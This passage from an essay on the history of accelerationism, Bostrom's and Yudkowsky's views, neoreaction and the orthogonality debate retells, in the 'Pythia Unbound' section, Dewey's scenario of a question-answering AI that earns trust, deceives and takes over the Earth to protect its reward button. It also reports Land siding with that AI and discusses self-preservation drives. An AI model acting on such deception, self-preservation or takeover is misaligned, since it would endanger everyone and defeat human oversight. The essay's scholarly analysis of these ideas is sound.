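minds at a time. Each century of delay in settling these stars would then cost about $10^{38}$ possible lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ every second. Even if only ordinary biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

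Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, although it looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could flourish for one billion, a delay of ten million years would take away 1 percent of its future. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much. No policy could realistically delay technology by more than decades, so almost any gain in safety outweighs the delay. Bostrom condensed this into the rule "Minimize existential risk!"

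The argument depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about people already alive should put more weight on speed, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Bostrom (2026) takes up that view at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal disease. He says one could equally well claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

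He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk $x$ of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 percent.

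A gamble with a 96 percent chance of killing everybody would pass the first test, since 4 percent of 1,400 years is 56. Few people would take it, and Bostrom accepts that many would refuse even a coin flip between death and twice as many years. He therefore adds versions of the model in which extra years matter less the more of them a person has, and in which safety improves with time. In most of these versions, the best delay is no more than a few years. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because researchers would learn fastest with the real system to study. Legg had given a similar reason in 2008 for not trying to solve safety in advance.

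Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom had been more careful. In a note at the top of the version he posted online, he said that he had left out the analysis that counts future generations, and that finding the best date all things considered would require it. So he hasn't withdrawn his 2003 argument. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because only the earlier one counts future generations.

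### What Yudkowsky kept

In 2001 Yudkowsky looked forward to a future without involuntary pain or death, in which people could grow more intelligent without limit. He wrote that he had never heard a good argument that death is good. He has kept these transhumanist hopes and still wants superintelligence to arrive eventually.

He also kept most of his dislike of regulation. In *Raised in Technophilia* he discusses the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Thalidomide, a drug that other countries approved sooner, caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the agency's slow approvals prevent 5,000 casualties a year but cause at least 20,000 to 120,000 by keeping useful drugs from patients. He still thought his younger self had been largely right about who the enemies of progress were.

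He can hold this view and still oppose building superintelligence now, because a society can recover from a bad drug. Doctors notice the injuries and withdraw it, and later patients benefit from what they learned. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Pournelle had made a similar point about space travel, where someone who seals a pressure suit carelessly dies the first time. Yudkowsky recalls reading this as a boy and not taking it seriously, because only minor characters died that way.

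### Yudkowsky's position now

His view of bans later changed the most. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He expanded the case in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). According to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he and Soares want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms.

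Their treaty would have no end date, but they don't want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Yudkowsky published a guide to raising human intelligence in 1996 and offered his ideas on it again in 2002, so this part of his thinking has changed very little.

Yudkowsky had called such a ban impossible in 2001, arguing that computers would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI. The new proposal tries to prevent this by restricting the hardware and the research that would let people build AI with less of it. It also helps that the leading AI models now require huge data centers, which are hard to hide. But governments would have to cooperate for decades, and he used to say that humanity wasn't united enough for that. If he now thinks it might be, or that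 there is no better option, he has to accept the kind of gamble he criticized Joy for.

Bostrom's model shows where he and Yudkowsky differ. If the risk today is above 97 percent, it is better not to launch even by Bostrom's simplest calculation, and if research hardly reduces that risk, it is best never to launch under his model. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky's estimate is sound.

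### The dispute over his track record

In a comment on the 2008 essay, a reader called Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had reduced his confidence in his current thinking. The question became more pressing as Yudkowsky's forecasts became more pessimistic and the dates he had once predicted for nanotechnology and the Singularity passed.

In June 2022 *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the case against relying on his numbers. Its author admits to picking examples that count against Yudkowsky, but thinks this is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successes. One example comes from Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson about the intelligence explosion. The author reads him as expecting a small program on modest hardware to abruptly multiply economic output by more than a trillion, and thinks his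 arguments were far too weak for such an extreme prediction.

Yudkowsky later recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. The author thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify that figure, and prefers an estimate in the low to middle single digits, in percent, for this century. The author grants that Yudkowsky has disowned his writings from before 2003, but says Yudkowsky has only explained why he was slow to see the danger of AI, not why he expected powerful technologies so soon. The 2008 essays fit that description. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky blames himself for overlooking the danger of nanotechnology, but not for getting its date wrong.

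Yudkowsky's defenders reply that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will get some of them wrong. One commenter says that more cautious people look better only because they never predicted anything important, and points out that effective altruists had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Even Yudkowsky's critic concedes that Hanson, who argued against him in the debate, had praised CYC, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

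Yudkowsky has also had successes. Longterm Wiki lists a 2021 bet in which he gave AI more than a 16 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI reached it. This is only modest evidence for his judgment, since 16 percent is well below even odds. AI has also advanced very quickly since the post appeared, though the leading systems have used enormous amounts of computing power, which he had not expected them to need.

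The defenders' best argument is that an original thinker is valuable for noticing which dangers matter, even if their probability estimates are wrong. The commenter adds that halving one of Yudkowsky's estimates would rarely change which AI safety projects deserve money. That may be true of grants, but 5 percent and 99 percent differ by much more than a factor of two, and that difference could determine whether a worldwide ban is worthwhile.

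Yudkowsky's early errors are a reason to doubt that he can know doom is nearly certain, but they don't make his original plan any safer. That plan assumed that a superintelligence would do what is right, and a critic who puts the risk of doom at 5 percent has no more reason to believe this than Yudkowsky does.

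## Accelerationism gets its name and divides, 2010–2022

### A critic's label

The tradition that ran from Marx to Land had no name until Benjamin Noys called it accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), a book with a broader subject. Noys argued that leading European philosophers had become too fond of affirming and creating, and too wary of opposing anything. He thought this made them sound like the capitalists they meant to resist, who also praise novelty and creativity. He traced part of the problem to three French books of the 1970s, *Anti-Oedipus*, *Libidinal Economy* and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976). Baudrillard had accused the other two books of merely copying capitalism's emphasis on flow and circulation. He looked for a point at which the system would turn against itself, and found it in death, which he said the system could not program.

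Noys called all this "accelerationism" and objected that there was nobody to carry it out. Deleuze and Guattari had hoped for a new kind of person, loosely modeled on the schizophrenic, who would push capitalism's dissolving tendencies to the limit. "Where are the schizophrenics?" Noys asked. Without them, he argued, the theory amounts to hoping that "capitalism will do the work for us", which he compared to trusting Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also thought these writers had attacked the regulated, orderly capitalism of the postwar decades just as governments were starting to deregulate it, which left them with little to say against the purer capitalism that followed.

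Noys (2014) traces the idea for *Malign Velocities* to the early 1990s, when he came across Land's work while writing a thesis and called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism", after Britain's free-market prime minister. He later found that the word "accelerationism" came from *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny. He had read the novel and supposes he remembered the word unconsciously. In Glenn's (2025) summary of the novel in *SEMIOPUNK (30)*, the officers of a colony ship make themselves immortal with advanced technology, pose as Hindu gods and keep technology from everyone else. A newspaper article excerpted by getAbstract describes Zelazny's Accelerationists as revolutionaries who want to take this society "to a higher level" by changing its attitude to technology. They have more in common with the left accelerationists of the 2010s than with Lyotard.

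Some of Noys's opponents soon adopted the label. Monoskop, an online archive, lists a workshop on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, a London college, on September 14, 2010. Mark Fisher, who wanted to use the name for an active left-wing project, invited Noys. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, suggests that accelerationism appealed partly because life seemed to keep speeding up without anything really changing, a "frenetic standstill" that accelerationists proposed to escape by going faster still.

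In 2011 *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's essays, brought him new readers. In 2014 its co-editor Maya B. Kronic, then known as Robin Mackay, and the philosopher Armen Avanessian published *#Accelerate*, an anthology that runs from Marx through Lyotard and Land to writers of the 2010s. The editors partly invented the tradition they collected, since Marx and Lyotard had never called themselves accelerationists.

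As these readers split into camps, bloggers and Twitter users began to label each version of accelerationism with a letter and "/acc". The labels included L/Acc for left, R/Acc for right, U/Acc for unconditional and G/Acc for gender accelerationism. The founders of e/acc followed the same pattern in 2022.

| Variant | What should speed up | Who would do it | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Technology, freed from the profit motive | An organized left | Less work, and a society beyond capitalism |
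| Right | Capitalism, without political limits | Capital itself | Growth and intelligence for their own sake |
| Unconditional | Nothing that people can select | Nobody | None that people can choose |
| Xenofeminist | Technology that can change bodies | Feminists who take control of it | The abolition of gender |
| Militant | The breakdown of society | Far-right extremists | A whites-only state |

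### Left accelerationism

Nick Srnicek, a friend of Fisher's, and Alex Williams published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They began with climate change and financial crisis, and complained that the left had no serious plan for either and put its energy into marches, occupations and local experiments. They called this "folk politics" and considered it far too small to affect a worldwide system.

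Their main economic claim is that capitalism now holds technology back. Competition once drove firms to invent, but Srnicek and Williams argue that firms now fight over patents and sell "marginally better consumer gadgetry". They also recall the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would eventually work three hours a day, and say that work has instead spread into the rest of people's lives.

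They therefore distinguish speed from acceleration. A phone company that releases a slightly faster model every year has speed, because it moves faster in the same direction. Acceleration in their sense includes the ability to change direction. For example, a different society might take the software a retailer uses to predict each store's sales and use it to plan production around what people need. Their own example is Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage the economy with computers. They admit it failed, but blame the political and technical limits of the time.

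Srnicek and Williams also tried to say who would do the accelerating, an account Noys had found missing from the French books. They wanted to imitate the Mont Pelerin Society, a circle of free-market thinkers who had spent decades developing ideas before governments adopted them. The left would build similar institutions, bring the media closer to popular control and unite people in insecure jobs. Srnicek and Williams wanted some of this to happen outside open assemblies, and wrote that "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion all have their place".

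In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams reduced the program to four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone and a weaker work ethic. The demands support one another. People with a basic income can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to pay more to fill them, and the higher wages give them a reason to buy machines.

The book no longer used the word "accelerationism". According to Fisher, they dropped it because so many people thought it meant making capitalism worse to bring on a revolution.

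Janis, in *The Future is the Past*, objects that governments would have to take over industry to meet three of the four demands, and that owners would not allow this peacefully. Janis points to France in the 1980s, where investors moved their money abroad in response to fairly modest reforms, and to Greece in 2015, where a left-wing government ended up imposing austerity. Supporters of the demands could reply that France introduced a 35-hour week in 2000 without nationalizing anything. Full automation is harder, because a government can only influence which machines are bought as long as private owners make the decision.

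According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, the Italian theorist Franco Berardi argues that acceleration only makes capital more powerful. Srnicek and Williams can answer that this is true of speed, which they don't want either. But their distinction between speed and acceleration helps only if the left can gain enough control to change direction, and until then faster technology mostly benefits the people who own it. *Days of Phuture Past*, an essay on the website Non, prefers the philosopher Walter Benjamin's comparison of revolution to pulling the emergency brake on a train.

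AI has advanced rapidly since 2013, mostly at private companies. This is evidence against the claim that capitalism now produces little but gadgets, but not against the complaint that owners decide what the technology is for.

### Right accelerationism

Land wanted capitalism to run without limits, and he thought the left had no way to separate technology from it. He also argued that capital transforms itself more thoroughly than any revolution could, so revolutionaries have nothing to add. Kronic summed up Land's position as a willingness to "totally abandon all caution" about what capital might do to people and the planet, for the sake of greater intelligence.

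Vincent Lê argues that capitalism itself hinders this. Once companies have a profitable position, they often protect it by cutting back on research and new equipment. Land can reply that competitors will overtake a company that stops improving, unless the state protects it. He blamed most of the delay on politics, including the bank rescues after the 2008 financial crisis.

Patents show why this is hard to settle. A patent lets a company keep rivals from using an invention for about twenty years, which can slow its spread. Land could point out that the state grants patents, and Lê that companies lobby to keep them. If businesses keep using their wealth to buy political protection, then capitalism produces some of its own brakes, and these will soon return if they are removed.

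Janis thinks that Land later abandoned his position, and quotes an interview that asked Land about the celebration of chaos in "Meltdown". After a long silence, Land said that nobody can make an ideology purely out of "entropic social collapse". It seemed to him from history that "the party of chaos is suppressed by the party of order", and he told his younger admirers that they had no program. When one of the interviewers remarked that he sounded like a left accelerationist, Land answered that anyone who acts consistently has a program in a minimal sense. That is reasonable, but Land was conceding that people's decisions can help or hinder acceleration, and he had once denied that it depended on anyone's will.

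### Unconditional accelerationism

The unconditional accelerationists thought that the left and the right had both tried to set political conditions on a process that can't be subject to any. Vincent Garton, one of the group's bloggers, thought that asking "What is to be done?" already assumes that humans are in charge. His own answers were "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go." He argued that people may pursue whatever they think is good, but the main ends they serve will not be their own.

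Suppose a programmer joins a solar-power company to fight climate change and writes software that finds the best sites for panels. An oil company then adapts it to find drilling sites. The programmer acted freely and may even have done some good, but she also helped industry grow in a direction she opposed.

Janis asks why people who think nobody can affect the future write so many blog posts about it. Defenders reply that their theory is a description, like the theory of gravity, so it doesn't need a plan of action, and that people can write about something without hoping to change it.

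This answers Janis, but markets, unlike comets, consist of what people do, and people have sometimes steered a technology. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries banned human cloning, and no confirmed case has appeared since. The unconditional accelerationists could reply that there was little money in human cloning, and that profitable technologies are much harder to stop. That claim is more plausible but weaker, because it implies that people can sometimes steer technology.

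### Xenofeminism and "blacceleration"

Laboria Cuboniks, a feminist collective, published *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation* in 2015. Its members want to use technology to abolish gender and don't accept biological sex as a fixed limit. They don't call themselves accelerationists, but like the left accelerationists they want to repurpose existing technology. The philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim object that left accelerationists who want to keep redefining humanity overlook the welfare of individuals. A xenofeminist could reply that someone who wants to change her body is usually thinking of her own welfare.

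The artist and critic Aria Dean proposed "blacceleration" in 2017. Accelerationists such as Land distinguish humans from capital and look forward to something inhuman that will replace us. Dean argued that slavery had already broken down this distinction, because slave owners treated black people as both human beings and capital. She objected that accelerationists reject "the human" without asking whom that category had left out. Land might answer that he meant machines, not people whom others treat as machines, but this doesn't meet her objection.

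### Did anyone want to make things worse?

Noys's phrase "the worse the better" suggested that accelerationists hoped misery would provoke a revolt. In *Malign Velocities* he still held that Deleuze and Guattari wanted to speed up capitalism in order to "generate its meltdown". Even Avanessian and Kronic, who edited *#Accelerate* together, disagreed about this. Avanessian said that all accelerationists believe capitalism's contradictions must be "countered by their own aggravation", but Kronic said that no accelerationist author had ever advocated this.

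The texts mostly support Kronic. Deleuze and Guattari denied that anything dies of its contradictions, Lyotard saw no way out of capitalism, and Land wants it to flourish. Baudrillard looked for a collapse, but he didn't expect poverty to cause it. Marx's speech on free trade comes closest to contradicting Kronic, but Marx didn't think tariffs would save the workers, so he wasn't choosing misery over a better alternative.

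Other people have held the view that critics attribute to accelerationists. Some Chinese dissidents call Xi Jinping the "Accelerator-in-Chief" because they expect his authoritarian rule to hasten the Communist Party's fall, and they think others should let it happen. Although he disliked Donald Trump, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek said in 2016 that he would vote for him if he were American, because Trump was more likely to disrupt the political order. Garton notes that radicals have had such hopes for centuries, and that people called the idea catastrophism a hundred years ago.

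Noys criticized the strategy in *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis*, an essay on Eurozine's website. He compared it to a religious belief in providence, because it assumes that history is on our side. If history isn't, people who make things worse may simply be left with something worse. One of his examples was Berardi, who had interpreted the financial crisis as the death of capitalism. Berardi later criticized left accelerationism.

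### Militant accelerationism

Far-right militants do want to make things worse, because they hope to found a white state after society collapses. Xenogothic instead interprets them as trying to provoke a defensive reaction that strengthens capitalism against the left. That interpretation fits poorly with the militants' belief that nothing in the present order is worth saving.

American neo-Nazis were promoting this doctrine in the 1970s, before Land had published anything, but the far right only began calling it accelerationism in the late 2010s. Several analysts, including the journalist Zack Beauchamp, think the word probably came from Land indirectly. Land had joined the neoreactionaries, who mixed online with the alt-right, a loose far-right movement. In 2018 the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, found that some users of a neo-Nazi blog named neoreaction as an influence.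 The word may have reached the militants this way, but this evidence doesn't prove it. They might instead have found it in the Italian far-right philosopher Julius Evola, who had written of a "path of acceleration" through the destructive processes of the modern age.

The militants may therefore have taken the word from Land, but not the doctrine. He wants industry and technology to grow without limit, and a collapse would destroy the power stations, factories and trade that make this possible. In the interview that Janis quotes, he called social collapse "a bad flag for acceleration". He was talking about the chaos in his own early writing, but his reason also applies to the militants, because frightened people tend to support whoever promises order. The militants answer that present society must die anyway, but this gives them no reason to expect that the state they want would follow.

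The association has damaged the other accelerationists. Xenogothic's *Accelerationism and Ideological Breakdown* grants that some killers call themselves accelerationists but argues that the word has become a scapegoat for everything people think is wrong. It compares this to what happened to Georges Sorel, a French theorist of revolution.

### Noys pronounces it dead

In November 2025 Noys published a new preface to *Malign Velocities* in which he called accelerationism a corpse. He meant the cultural movement that had embraced technology and abstract thought to break through to a society after capitalism, and he could find very few remaining members. He compared it to Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and machines and then exhausted itself.

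Noys partly blames the accelerationists' uncritical attitude to technology. He thinks they were right to challenge the left's fear of machines but mostly replaced it with an equally unthinking love of them. He also criticizes himself for underestimating Nietzsche's influence. In his view, even the left accelerationists adopted Nietzsche's reliance on myth and will, which conflicted with their hopes for a more equal society.

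Noys thinks that right accelerationism has lasted and that the questions the movement raised have outlived it. The spread of AI has made it more urgent to ask who controls technology and whether machines will replace people.

His verdict depends on a definition that leaves out Land, who never wanted a society after capitalism. The verdict is also truer of the name than of the ideas. Srnicek and Williams had stopped using the name ten years earlier but kept much of their program, and in 2019 the British writer Aaron Bastani set out a similar program in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*.

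## Contact between Nick Land, neoreaction and the rationalists, 2007–2022

Whatever Land knew of the extropians in the 1990s, by 2013 he was writing about the rationalists on his blog and disputing their ideas about AI. He and the rationalists also had mutual acquaintances through neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement he had joined.

### Neoreaction

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer in San Francisco, began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in April 2007. He argued that democracies govern badly because nobody owns the state, so nobody profits from running it well. He also thought that universities and the press hold more power than elected officials. He called these institutions "the Cathedral" because he thought they all preach the same progressive faith without anyone giving orders. He wanted to turn the state into a company with a chief executive. Residents would have no vote, but they could move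 away, so the chief executive would have to please them.

Land took up these ideas in "The Dark Enlightenment", an essay he published in installments in 2012. Evans (2025), in *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA*, quotes its slogan, "No voice, free exit", and its claim that for hardcore neoreactionaries democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". Land cited Dubai and Singapore as examples of good government without meaningful democracy. According to Evans, he also endorsed scientific racism's claims about race and IQ.

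The scheme depends on the right to leave, but a ruler who controls the army and faces no voters has little reason to respect that right. East Germany, for example, built a wall when too many of its workers left.

Neoreaction suited Land because he thought democratic governments slow capitalism down by protecting people from it. Other neoreactionaries wanted to restore religious authority or favored ethnic nationalism. *Book review* (jessicata, 2024) describes how Land eventually told neoreactionaries who, like him, mainly wanted free markets and technology that they weren't reactionaries and should probably go their own way. The reviewer, Jessica Taylor, once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Land knew Yarvin through Yarvin's writing, and they first met in February 2026.

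### People and money

Yarvin often commented on *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were writing. He started his own blog only five months after *Overcoming Bias* opened, so at most he gained readers from it, contrary to the common story that he found his first readers there and then left to start a blog. In January 2010 he and Hanson debated "futarchy", Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a country's goals and betting markets should choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Yarvin argued against it because he wanted one executive in charge.

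Michael Anissimov is a closer link. He was media director of the Singularity Institute and left in 2013, the year he helped start *More Right*, a neoreactionary blog whose name plays on *LessWrong*.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, funded both sides. He gave the Singularity Institute more than a million dollars, beginning in 2006, and his venture fund later invested in Tlon, the company Yarvin co-founded in 2013 to build a new kind of computer network. Thiel backed many other projects, and his interest in these two doesn't show that either side took ideas from the other.

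Neoreactionaries were a tiny minority among the rationalists. In a 2016 survey of *LessWrong* and related communities, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 percent, chose the label. Others may have read Yarvin with some sympathy without calling themselves neoreactionaries. When the news site TechCrunch linked the two groups in November 2013, Yudkowsky replied that *More Right* was not an offshoot of *LessWrong* and that *LessWrong* was explicitly in favor of the Enlightenment.

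Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the most widely read rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, examined the movement more carefully. In March 2013 he summarized its ideas as persuasively as he could, and that October he published a book-length rebuttal, "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ". Reactionaries claimed that life had become more dangerous and disorderly since the age of kings. Alexander responded with figures on crime and war, and pointed to the many rebellions and disputed successions under monarchies.

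Alexander found Land's account of competition more convincing. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) he agreed that unrestrained competition eventually destroys whatever doesn't help people compete. For example, if one factory saves money by dumping its waste in a river, its rivals must do the same or lose business, even if all the owners like to fish there. Land wanted to let this process run, but Alexander hoped people would build a superintelligence with human values that could stop it.

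Land borrowed topics and vocabulary. He wrote about Roko's basilisk, named after a *LessWrong* user who speculated in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which made it famous. Taylor reports that Land called this a "spectacular failure at community management". Land was delighted that a machine nobody had built was already frightening people, because this was very close to what the CCRU had meant by hyperstition. He also wrote a post called "Extropy", a word that Taylor traces to Max More's institute. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê and Land discuss politics as "a friendly AI project", using Yudkowsky's old name for his research.

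This is evidence that ideas passed mostly from the rationalists to Land, and it dates from more than ten years after Yudkowsky stopped wanting to build superintelligence quickly.

### Land's case against orthogonality

Land's main disagreement with the rationalists was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He first argued about it with Anissimov, who had brought the idea from the Singularity Institute. Anissimov held that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land thought this was the same mistake as expecting a superintelligence to serve a goal that someone else had chosen.

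Land set out his view in a 2013 post, "Against Orthogonality". He began with an argument that his opponents accept, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that an AI with nearly any goal will usually also try to stay in existence, gather resources and work efficiently, because these help it achieve that goal. Land claimed that these "drives", which most people treat as means to an end, "exhaust the domain of real purposes", a passage Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

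He reasoned that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful ones. Curiosity, for instance, helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and some of their descendants now spend their lives on pure mathematics. Land concluded that an advanced mind's values will grow out of what makes it effective, and that it will value intelligence above all because intelligence helps with everything else.

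In later posts Land added that a mind can't become very intelligent unless it wants to think. He argued that a mind that examines everything else will also examine its goals, and will stop serving a stupid one. He pointed out that natural selection "designed" humans to spread their genes, and that humans, once clever enough, invented contraception.

Land also rewrote one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to protect its goals for the same reason. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thought Gandhi should take it, because refusing would mean trusting something more than intelligence to tell him what is right. But Gandhi could also look for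 a safer way to become smarter, or take a smaller dose and see what happens.

"Pythia Unbound", also from 2013, shows what Land hoped for. It responds to a magazine article in which Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, imagined an AI that answers questions and wants people to press its reward button as often as possible. *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* quotes the beginning of the scenario. The AI gives useful answers until people trust it. When someone then asks it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the design for a virus that is really a tiny machine under its control. The machines turn the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and defending it, even against the eventual expansion of the sun. Dewey meant this as a warning. Land sided with the AI, but he thought the button was a silly goal and wanted it to work on its own intelligence instead. He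 named it Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi.

### Land and the young Yudkowsky

In 1997 Yudkowsky also denied that intelligence and goals are independent. He believed that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. Armstrong argues against this belief in *General Purpose Intelligence*, saying that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI works out which actions will earn the most reward, and it reasons the same way whatever the reward is for.

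Neither Land nor the young Yudkowsky promised that humans would survive. But Yudkowsky thought that if a superintelligence killed everyone, it would be because this was right by a standard that applied to humans too. Land offers no such justification, and he dismissed the objection that a mind with only Omohundro's drives would doom humanity, because a frightening conclusion can still be true. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he still believes that superintelligence will kill us all. Yudkowsky now agrees, but wants to prevent it.

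Both men also thought that building a greater mind should come before everything else. For the young Yudkowsky, this was the Interim Meaning of Life. Land argued that whatever people want, a greater mind would be better at getting it, and concluded, "Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." Land's argument has the weakness that Bostrom had pointed out to Yudkowsky in 1998. A greater mind will get people what they want only if it cares about what they want, and Land says it won't.

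### Can self-improvement serve any goal?

The rationalists reply that an AI can value intelligence purely as a means. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and has 100 years to make them. It can make a million a year now, and each year it spends improving itself doubles that rate. If it improves itself for $k$ years and then makes paperclips for the rest, it ends up with

$$2^k \times (100 - k) \text{ million paperclips.}$$

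An AI that starts making paperclips at once produces 100 million. It would produce the most by improving itself for 98 or 99 years and making paperclips only at the end. Until then, it would behave like a mind that values intelligence for its own sake. So even if every advanced AI tries to become smarter, this won't show that intelligence is its final goal. Taylor expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer to pursue similar projects, such as capturing the sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy, for perhaps millions of years before their behavior diverges.

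Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his view, makes a related argument. If aliens offered a superintelligence a fortune to make paperclips, it would surely work out how. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans, so having that goal needn't make it less intelligent. Land would answer that something is wrong with a mind that never asks whether paperclips are worth making. But such a mind could ask the question and, like Bostrom's bench-making machine, still judge the answer by its present goal.

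A skeptic quoted in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* objects that there may be hidden limits on which minds are possible, just as none of the infinitely many whole numbers has two different prime factorizations. Yudkowsky replies with the Gandhi argument and mathematical models of agents that build successors with the same goals. These models make stable goals plausible, but they are far simpler than any real AI.

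Land's best argument is that competition may favor AIs that don't try to preserve their goals. An AI that wants to keep its goal of making paperclips has to check that each improved version of itself still has that goal. A rival that doesn't care what it turns into can skip the checks and improve faster, so it may win if the two are closely matched. But if one AI gets far enough ahead, it has time to make the checks and can stop rivals from appearing.

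*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) defends a more modest version of Land's position. It accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible, and denies only that we should expect a mind that keeps rewriting itself to retain such a crude goal. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace argued that even a sole ruler can't escape competition forever, citing Rome and the British Empire, which both decayed from within after becoming dominant. But emperors die and their successors want different things, whereas an AI could keep an exact copy of its original goal and compare every later version with it.

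Competition also doesn't obviously favor intelligence. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a *LessWrong* post that argues much as Land does, concludes that the only real goal is to go on existing. Bacteria have done that for more than three billion years without a brain. Contraception doesn't show that minds come to value intelligence above all, either. People who use it have abandoned the "goal" of spreading their genes, but mostly for things like free time, careers and a comfortable life with the children they already have. Their example suggests that goals can drift in many directions as minds get smarter.

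Taylor reaches roughly this conclusion in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor thinks intelligence does change goals, partly by making them more consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping until the money runs out. A smarter agent would notice this and change its preferences. But many sets of preferences are consistent, and the theory of rational choice gives no basis for choosing among them. Learning can also upset a goal. For example, an AI that had to protect people's souls would need to decide what to do if it concluded that souls don't exist.

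Critics of the orthogonality thesis have a stronger argument when they say that its defenders conclude too much from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of proving that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then talking as if it were likely. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, also points out that a possible mind may be neither stable nor at all probable. This matters for estimates of the danger, but it doesn't help Land, who needs to show that all advanced minds end up wanting the same thing.

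Even if he could show that, people would not have to want it too. Pollack, a conservative blogger, grants for the sake of argument that our values are only by-products of evolution, with no higher basis. In that case, he says, he is free to choose his own goals, and he might choose to love his neighbor or help human societies flourish. Land had dismissed such concerns as "monkey business", and Pollack replies that either way he is "with the monkeys".

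## The doctrine of effective accelerationism, 2022–2023

### How e/acc began

Land expected machine intelligence to outgrow human purposes, and he didn't expect people to survive it. In 2022 a few Twitter users described a similar process in the language of physics, but were far more optimistic about the outcome. They had met in Twitter's live audio rooms, where between five and twenty people talked until three or four in the morning. In a 2023 discussion that diyhpl.us transcribed, Jezos said he thought a user called Zesty had come up with the movement's name.

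In May 2022 four of the group, who posted as Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Zestular and Creatine Cycle, launched e/acc with a newsletter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Jezos's announcement that it came from the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users replied asking what e/acc was. On July 10 Jezos and Bayeslord published their "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, but his identity became public only in December 2023.

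The notes are short on purpose. Bayeslord said the founders hadn't wanted to spend their time writing 50,000-word rebuttals for *LessWrong*, and had found that publishing only the principles gave critics less to attack. Verdon explained himself at greater length in December 2023, in the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Fridman read out four goals from another e/acc post:

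- to harness more energy, starting with nuclear fission
- to increase the population and the economy
- to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can
- to spread to other planets and stars

The founders offered physics as the reason for the rest of the doctrine, but many supporters don't care about the physics. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc*, a *LessWrong* discussion, says most of them just like new technology and see people who want to stop AI much as they would see people who wanted to ban penicillin.

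### The argument from physics

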